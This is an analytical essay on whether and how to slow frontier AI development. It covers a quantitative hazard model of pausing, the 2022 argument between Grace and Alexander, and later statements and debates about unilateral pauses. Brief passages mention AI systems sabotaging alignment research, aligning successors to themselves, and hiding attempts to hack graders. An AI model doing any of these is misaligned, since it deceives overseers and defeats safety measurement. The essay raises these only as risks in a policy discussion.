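To support the stronger claim, Amodei would have to show that researchers can learn enough from present models in a year or two, and that those lessons will still protect people from much more capable models. Lifland would have to show that the research takes longer, or that its lessons stop working as AI improves. He could also be right if researchers find a good method in 2027 but need until 2035 to gather convincing evidence that it works, since "high confidence" requires that evidence too.

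### How danger and safety knowledge interact

Neither of them says how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. Gan makes that quantity explicit in a model and asks how large it would have to be. The model covers the period from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which takes 18 months at full speed.

Gan divides the danger into two parts. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it accumulates for as long as the model runs. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. Similarly, a mountaineer is exposed to thin air for as long as they stay near the summit and risks a fall on every stretch of the climb.

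Safety knowledge lowers both hazards in the same proportion:

hazard per month = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is the number of units gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 units to it halves the hazard. In the main scenario this knowledge never goes out of date, so a month of research makes every later model safer.

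The hazard is a rate, and it can be greater than 1. A steady rate of 0.05 a month gives about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in a month, and a steady rate of 2.82 gives about 94 percent. To find the chance over the whole period, Gan adds up the hazard to get a total, H, and calculates

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A total of 1.386 gives the 75 percent chance that Gan uses for development at full speed.

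In Gan's model, a company that puts its usual 5 percent of compute into safety research gains 0.086 units of knowledge a month, and each month's gain removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If the company put all its compute into safety research, it would use 20 times as much compute but learn only 2.74 times as fast, at 0.236 units a month. This is because Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute, and that extra compute brings diminishing returns for the other half.

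### Whether enough knowledge could arrive in time

A government can promise both a ceiling on risk and a limit on delay only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could then overtake. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes ln(57), or about 4.05, units of knowledge. At the assumed rate of 0.236 units a month, that research would take 17.2 of the 30 months available, so it must be at least 17.2 / 30, or 0.57, times as productive to finish in time.

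If productivity were half what the calculation assumes, the company would need 34.4 months. Pausing at a different time or reordering the research would not help, because the calculation already puts every chip into safety research from the first day.

Even a productivity above 0.57 might not be enough, because the calculation leaves no compute for developing the AI and omits step hazard. Keeping the promises would still allow a 77 percent chance of catastrophe if the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months. A policy that keeps the hazard at or below the ceiling therefore makes AI reasonably safe only if the hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time.

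### Learning first and developing later

Gan finds a policy that can keep both promises. The company puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months and leaves its AI at the level of an Automated Coder. It then develops stronger AI at the same pace as it would have without the delay, so it reaches each later stage a year late.

The policy works because the company's stock of chips keeps growing. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so it quadruples during the year of waiting. Capability research that would have used 50 percent of the company's compute before the wait needs only 12.5 percent after it, which leaves 87.5 percent for safety.

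This keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At that productivity, the company gains 1.96 units of knowledge in the first year and 2.78 during development, for a total of 4.74. It needs more than 4.05 because step hazard doubles the danger at the end. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work.

If research is as productive as Gan assumes, with a productivity of 1, the policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 2 percent. At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance. The risk at full speed would also be higher than 75 percent in that case, so comparing 8 percent with 75 percent understates the policy's benefit.

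Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. They get no service for the first two and a half years, because every chip goes to research until development ends. If a company could count on safety research being as productive as assumed, it could shorten the learning period and keep serving customers during development, so much less value would be lost. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce this loss and also make safety more certain.

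The policy also works only if lessons learned from an Automated Coder still protect people from much stronger AI. If half of that knowledge became obsolete along the way, the policy would fail at the research productivity Gan assumes, because it would need 1.07 times as much. Amodei saw the same problem in 2023. He thinks models have since become capable enough for people to learn lasting lessons from them, but nobody can be sure until the stronger models exist.

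### How slowing down can raise the risk

State hazard is a serious argument against delay. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article, summarizes work by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who find that faster technological progress is often safer in the long run. If developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means spending less time at each dangerous stage.

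If safety research achieved nothing, slower development would leave step hazard unchanged and add months of state hazard. Under that assumption, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute in Gan's scenario would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring researchers to use a model 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds most of its delay near the end, when AI is most dangerous.

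A 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learned nothing, because the paused model is fairly safe to run and the chips that accumulate let the company pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. This result depends on Gan's assumption that a large advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year. If rushing makes mistakes more likely, the pause could raise the risk.

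A ceiling can also fail when research is weak. If research is a quarter as productive as assumed, and the chance of catastrophe at full speed is still set at 75 percent, the ceiling raises that chance to 95 percent. To stay under the ceiling, the company has to develop so slowly that many months of moderate danger add up to more risk than a few months of extreme danger.

Gan compares several rules under ten assumptions about safety research, such as weaker research or knowledge that fades. A pause that moves compute from capability research to safety lowers the risk in all ten cases, by 21 to 68 points. Setting minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety also lowers it in every case, by 15 to 71 points. The ceiling's effect ranges from lowering the risk by 74 points to raising it by 24. It raises the risk, for example, when a fifth of safety compute also makes AI more capable,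 which is plausible because much research serves both purposes.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest against rules that only slow companies down, and much weaker against rules that also put the compute this frees into safety research early.

### Pausing early or late

Gan values a month of pause with a simple formula:

hazard saved = m × A − w

Here m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard still to come, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model running for that month. At the start, with the usual 5 percent of compute used for safety research, mA − w = 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. The result is positive because nearly all the hazard is still to come, so new knowledge can reduce much of it, while waiting adds almost no hazard.

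Halfway up the capability range, which the company reaches after about 15 months at full speed, the same formula gives a risk reduction of 0.09 and an added risk of 0.053. Less than a third of the original benefit remains. The added risk has grown because the model is now dangerous to run. By the end of the range, running it for a month is about 250 times as hazardous as at the start.

Late research could still be better if stronger models made it more productive. Researchers would have to learn about 1.9 times as much in a month of pause at the halfway point for it to be worth as much as a month at the start. In Gan's scenario, the best time for a year-long pause stays the same even if productivity triples by the end of development, because at the halfway point productivity is only about 1.7 times its starting level. Gan found a nine-month wait best in one case, but that also required half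 of early knowledge to become obsolete.

The AI Futures Project expects extra time to be much more valuable late in AI development, when smarter AI systems could help with alignment and governance. Bostrom's advice to build AGI quickly and pause afterward relies on a similar idea. But help from AI is useful only if people can trust it. The project also warns that AI systems may become able to sabotage research and align the next model to themselves. A late pause could then look productive even though a misaligned system was producing worthless safety research.

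The two sides are closer than "early" and "late" suggest. Gan's earliest pause begins at the Automated Coder milestone, and the AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly that point. In August, some of its members thought that pacing aggressively right away would clearly help, while others expected it to make little difference or help slightly. Starting earlier mostly adds time before the milestone, and less after it. But a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may recognize the milestone only after AI has passed more dangerous ones.

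By December, Lifland favored pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. That reason does not depend on how much researchers would learn in the first months.

### How the answer depends on one group's judgments

Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, including the judgment that a good system of safety cases could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. The project said it was highly uncertain and gave its numbers "for the sake of example".

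The 40 percent figure matters most here because Gan used it to work out how productive safety research is. He treated the safety-case system as a one-year pause at the start and calculated how much each month of research would have to achieve to bring the risk down from 75 to 40 percent. He got 8.3 percent a month, and the rest of the analysis relies on that rate. If the project's figure had been 60 percent instead of 40, he would have got about 3.6 percent.

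The model therefore can't show that extra time makes AI safer, because it is built on the judgment that a year would help a great deal. It can help work out what else follows if that judgment is right, and how much changes if it is wrong. The table applies Gan's equations to longer pauses and less productive research. The company pauses at Automated Coder, moves its capability compute into safety, and then develops AI at the original pace. The risk without a pause is 75 percent in every row.

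| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a 1-year pause | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 15% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Half | 38% | 16% | 3% | 2% |
| A quarter | 56% | 39% | 12% | 5% |
| A tenth | 68% | 61% | 42% | 23% |

Amodei's hope for an extra year or two is reasonable in the top row and perhaps the one below it. Lifland's call for many extra years fits the lower rows, where two years would leave a risk that almost nobody would accept. His own group supplied the judgment behind the top row, but the model stops at Top-Expert-Dominating AI and assumes that the danger ends there, perhaps because an AI of that level could help align its successors. Lifland is writing about superintelligence, which comes later and may be much harder to align.

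Many people think the starting risk is far below 75 percent. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. He reran the scenario with starting risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The necessary productivity was 0.57 each time, and the policy of learning first still needed 0.69.

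This agreement is weaker support than it looks. When Gan lowered the starting risk, he also lowered the ceiling, from 0.0492 a month to 0.0018 at a starting risk of 5 percent, so the final hazard was always 57 times the ceiling. He also assumed that a pause would cut the hazard in the same proportion. The results show that the arithmetic does not depend on pessimism about AI, but they provide no new evidence about how productive safety research is.

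The benefit of waiting depends on the starting risk. A year's pause that cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent might cut a lower starting risk from 25 to 10 percent, or from 5 to 2 percent. A government might accept a year's delay to cut the risk by 35 points but not by 3, even though a 3 percent chance of losing control of AI forever is still very large.

If progress from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI took 36 months instead of 18, the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to 0.50, because researchers would have more time. But if learning came first, customers would lose 43 percent of five years' service instead of 13 percent, because they would wait until month 48 for any service.

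Researchers could measure safety productivity by counting lesser failures, such as attempts to hack a grader, since they can't measure it by counting catastrophes. They could compare the counts before and after applying a new method, then try the method on the next few models. If it kept working, that would support Amodei's optimism. But a model that had learned to hide its attempts could produce the same results as one that had stopped making them, so researchers would also need a way to tell the two apart.

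## Whether safety advocates treat timelines as fate

Nobody has measured how much the risk would fall with extra time, so people who fear AI have good reason at least to consider delay. Critics say that safety advocates failed to consider it, and instead predicted when dangerous AI would arrive and prepared for that date as if nobody could change it.

Safety advocates would be fatalists about timelines if they left delay out of the options without an argument. Forecasting a date isn't fatalism, since an economist can expect a recession and still think the central bank could prevent it. Nor is it fatalism when a researcher who can't change the date drops a five-year project for a two-year one. Someone who considers delay and concludes that it would fail or do harm isn't a fatalist either, because they have given reasons that other people can check.

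### The argument over slowing AI in 2022

The best evidence that safety advocates treat timelines as fate comes from inside the field. In December 2022, Grace wrote that people worried about extinction had mostly dismissed or ignored the idea of actively slowing AI. She said they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, found it too hard, and then balked at stopping dangerous AI because that would mean coordinating a lot of people. She added that she could see only her own corner of a large community. People there did try not to speed AI up, and some talked about slowing it down later, but she found hardly anyone considering how to slow it down now.

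Grace suspected that people saw AI timelines as fixed partly because they treated any force that wasn't zero as unlimited. They counted a delay that couldn't last forever as no delay, and a regulation that would miss some dangerous projects as worthless. She allowed that this diagnosis might be unfair. Where it is accurate, it explains how someone could reasonably believe that nobody can stop AI forever and wrongly conclude that nobody can change when it arrives.

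Four months earlier, however, the blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, had given reasons in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022). He said readers asked him that question more than any other about AI safety. His main answer was that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt the ones that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and less careful companies would then take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

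Alexander made those dates up, but they show that he didn't think T_C was fixed. In his example, a campaign delays superintelligence by four or eight years. He opposed the campaign because he thought having a careful builder mattered more than the extra time, though he conceded that a thirty-year delay might change his conclusion. He was arguing about whether to delay, so his position isn't fatalism.

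He was less convincing on international agreements. He thought a deal with China sounded really hard, but when people in AI policy asked whether it was harder than aligning AI, he conceded the point. He reported that when he asked those people for their plan, they tended to say that somebody else was working on it. His essay therefore partly supports Grace, because although advocates had reasons for not slowing AI, few had worked out what slowing it would take.

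Some of the reluctance had little to do with strategy. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, points out that safety researchers and the people building AI both hope for a technological utopia. Grace had also noticed that some people hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age, and that others disliked sounding like Luddites.

### Grace's answers

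Grace answered the worry about losing a race with simple games. In the first, a player who builds weapons loses 1, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes 10 from the other. In the second, building AI destroys everything, so both players lose 10. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the last column averages the two games.

| Who builds | Ordinary arms race | Certain catastrophe | 50% chance of catastrophe |
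|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 | −11 | −6 |

With a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, each player does best by copying the other, like the two worried companies in the earlier example. With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance is below 45 percent and never build if it is above 90 percent. Grace invented the payoffs, so the exact percentages mean little, but they show that having a rival isn't enough to determine whether a player should race. She thought people had assumed there was a race without checking.

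She also built a more detailed model, in which slowing down can be best even when the rival is racing. In one case, unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and a player who puts everything into safety is certain to lose the race. Putting everything into safety is still that player's best choice, because half of the safety work also helps the rival, and making the winner safer is worth more to the player than winning. The result depends on the rival using the research, and Alexander doubted that the less careful companies would.

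Grace argued that a delay of a few years could do more than postpone death, because in that time safety research continues, governments change, and the public may come to support a longer delay. She also doubted that coordination required a world treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, though no agreement forbids it, because people know it would be bad for them. If people were equally sure that advanced AI would kill them, most would avoid building it. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted to having little evidence.

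Grace thought ignorant regulators slow things down every day without trying. She says American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed half a million people a year worldwide. The example supports her claim that caution can hold back a valuable technology for decades, but it also shows how much harm misplaced caution can do.

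### What changed after 2022

Grace's essay appears to have had a large effect. Later reviewers on advocates' forums called it very influential, and one dated a large shift toward slowing AI to about the time it came out. The same reviewer had misgivings about the campaigns that followed, because many relied on complaints about lost jobs or copyright, which would justify opposing a great deal of harmless technology.

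In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It called on governments to step in if companies would not stop. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no major company paused. Since then, it has been inaccurate to say that safety advocates as a group don't consider delay an option.

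Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has taken consistent positions on the deadline since 2022. That year, in passages that Grace quotes, he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He also argued that year that only a worldwide halt would remove the deadline. By 2023 he was calling for something close to that, a worldwide shutdown of large training runs. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, called for an international ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional, and they hope that nobody will build the AI it refers to.

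PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause, goes further and doubts that forecasts are much use. Its American leader has argued that the danger has been too high and too close for years, so a new estimate of the date rarely changes what anyone should do. On this view, people give up good projects that would peak in 2029 for worse, hurried ones. This is a sound warning against planning for a single year, but the date is easier to ignore for those who want to stop immediately. A government that could delay for only one year would need to know roughly when the threshold was coming to use that year well.

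In October 2025 another public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was wide agreement that it could be done safely. The AI Safety Newsletter reported a poll in which about two in three American adults said nobody should create superintelligence at least until it is proven safe and controllable. Critics such as the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement didn't explain how a ban would work. Alexander, who three years earlier had argued against antagonizing AI companies, defended the statement as a way to get people to work out the details.

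In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reason was that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Reporters interpreted this differently. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) treated it as a call to slow AI, whereas Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, pointed out that nobody had asked for an immediate slowdown. Stan is right about the text, in which the signatories ask only for the option to slow down. But some of them wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

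Two of the signatories, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, show how far opinion had moved. In 2023 they led the OpenAI team that gave itself four years to align superintelligence and made no provision for postponing it. Three years later both men, by then at other companies, asked for a way to gain more time. Sutskever added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

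### Those who would stop

Most of today's disagreement is about who should slow down and on what terms. The simplest answer is that companies should stop at once, whatever their rivals do. Scott Alexander calls this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Under his definition, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, worried employees should also quit and worried countries should restrict AI without waiting for others.

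Häggström supports SURA and has only contempt for what the companies have offered so far. In his fog analogy, Amodei's September proposal amounted to slowing the car from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. After Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, he decided 85 was more accurate than 50. He supposed that AI would need six more generations of models to escape human control, and that nobody would make any progress during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days.

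That estimate is generous to Anthropic. Gould and Bostock's model gives 37 days for the same rule, so Häggström is right that the offer is small. Amodei wants longer waits, but only if they apply to everyone. Häggström objects to that condition because he thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to avoid doing so, whether or not competitors follow.

A unilateral stop, though, can't move T_C by more than the company's lead unless it persuades other companies or governments to act. The practical case for SURA therefore depends on raising awareness, but Häggström's moral argument doesn't, because he thinks taking part is wrong even if somebody else would do the same thing.

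### Those who would slow down on conditions

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a compromise in which a leading company stops its frontier training runs, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if no one joins in. Suppose the company is three months ahead and stops for one month, with a 10 percent chance of setting off a year-long general pause. T_C then comes about two months later on average, and at worst the company loses a month of its lead. Irving admits that a conditional pause isn't necessarily easier to get than a simple one. Managers would have to judge from ambiguous signs whether others were following, and companies rarely act on evidence like that.

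*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. He opposes SURA because he thinks the mutual pause will probably fail, and the careful companies would then need a lead that they could use for safety work just before AI became dangerous. He calls this fallback Plan C.

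In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that Plan C is still racing, only described more gently. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. Every developer can tell itself that it is the careful one and must therefore get there first. Mowshowitz is less sure. He accepts that many of the good outcomes would come from Plan C, but he doubts that people who quit and speak out harm it much.

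Plan C also requires a lead that the company can use for safety research. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it needs one. On Gan's assumptions, a month with all of a company's compute in safety research would remove about a fifth of the remaining danger. That is worth having, but it is a small benefit for years of racing.

None of these people treats the date as fate. Plan C comes closest, because a company that follows it behaves until the last months as if nobody could delay AI. But the case for the plan depends on how likely a mutual pause is, and it would be wrong if one were more likely than Alexander thinks. The danger is that following the plan makes such a pause less likely, since companies that keep racing give their rivals a reason to race.

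### Those who oppose slowing or leave it to others

People who oppose slowing AI development disagree about whether it would work. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, thinks a pause by the leading companies would fail because the others would catch up, and the careful companies would lose the lead that lets them take precautions. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years.

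wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, worries that a pause would work too well. On this view, rapid progress depends on a flood of investment, and investors who took fright might not come back for a long time. A short pause would become an AI winter, and humanity might never get superintelligence at all. This is the opposite of fatalism about the date, since it makes T_C so easy to move that nobody should touch it. The importance of investment is real, as the spending forecasts show. But researchers would keep their methods, and computing would go on getting cheaper, so "never" seems a great exaggeration.

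Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear hard to understand. She compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say. She also thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little.

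Many alignment researchers take no part in this dispute and plan their work around a forecast. Most can't change the date alone, and their results would be useful with or without a slowdown. They would be fatalists only if they told governments that nothing could be done. The field as a whole has not chosen alignment over delay. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) observes that substantial money and effort now go to both.

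### Whether the warnings sped up the race

Advocates find it harder to answer a related charge, that their warnings helped start the race they feared. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was an early advocate of AI safety. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Alexander thinks OpenAI's creation probably started a race with DeepMind. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to found Anthropic and raised $580 million. Alexander says most of that money came from people won over by the company's promise of safety.

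Fatalism about AI seems to have been one reason to build it sooner. In a 2015 email that came out in a later lawsuit, Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men helped found OpenAI that year.

The founders' intentions were often good. Alexander speculates that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers in one place, under careful leaders, so that nobody would have to race. But adding a careful company can't by itself postpone T_C. It helps only if it later slows down, persuades others to, or makes AI safer by the time AI arrives. Meanwhile, the company's own progress may bring T_C forward.

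It is much less clear that warnings of *imminent* AI caused any of this. When Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, the experts in Bostrom's surveys still thought human-level AI was decades away. Bostrom's book described superintelligence as enormously powerful as well as dangerous, and the promise of power may be what attracted investors. Google had bought DeepMind the year before OpenAI was founded, and Facebook already had an AI laboratory. Commercial competition would probably have grown without any warnings, and it intensified after ChatGPT attracted a huge audience in late 2022.

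The evidence on national competition is similarly mixed. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, years before the public heard much about extinction from AI. Alexander wrote in 2022 that China wanted better surveillance and national prestige. The strongest evidence for the charge is from 2024. In June, a former OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, published a widely read series of essays predicting superintelligence within a few years and urging the United States to beat China to it. In November, a commission advising Congress recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The timing suggests that the essays influenced the commission, but doesn't prove it.

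Aschenbrenner's essays were also partly a call to race, which most warnings are not. A better test of warnings would be whether silence prevents a race, and some advocates tried it. According to Transformer, the field long avoided public attention for fear of setting off a race. The race came anyway, and industry lobbyists filled the gap the advocates had left. Nobody can say how many months the founders' choices took off T_C, but founding companies probably did shorten it, and by far more than publishing forecasts did.

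### Who gains from calling AI unstoppable

Company leaders have money at stake on both sides of the argument. A leader who calls AI unstoppable gives investors a reason to buy in and avoids blame for the results. The startup Mechanize, whose founders say full automation is inevitable, sponsored Decker's post against SURA, though Decker says his views are independent. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) reports that industry insiders and political groups are behind much of a recent wave of attacks on people who warn about AI. He grants that well-funded organizations also support the people giving the warnings.

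Shared limits can also commercially benefit the companies that ask for them. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the July statement, and Cheng (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits. If a limit binds everyone, the leading company doesn't have to slow down alone, and smaller rivals may find it harder to catch up. Alexander wrote in 2022 that rules allowing only three big companies to research AGI, slowly and carefully, would satisfy safety advocates and delight the three companies.

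We can't tell from these motives whether the leaders are sincere, because a leader who feared the race would also ask for shared limits. The specific limits a company supports are more informative. A rule that shuts out newcomers barely restricts the biggest developers, while a cap on research compute, enforced by auditors, would restrict them a great deal. A company that lobbied for such a cap would therefore be giving better evidence that it wanted the date to move.
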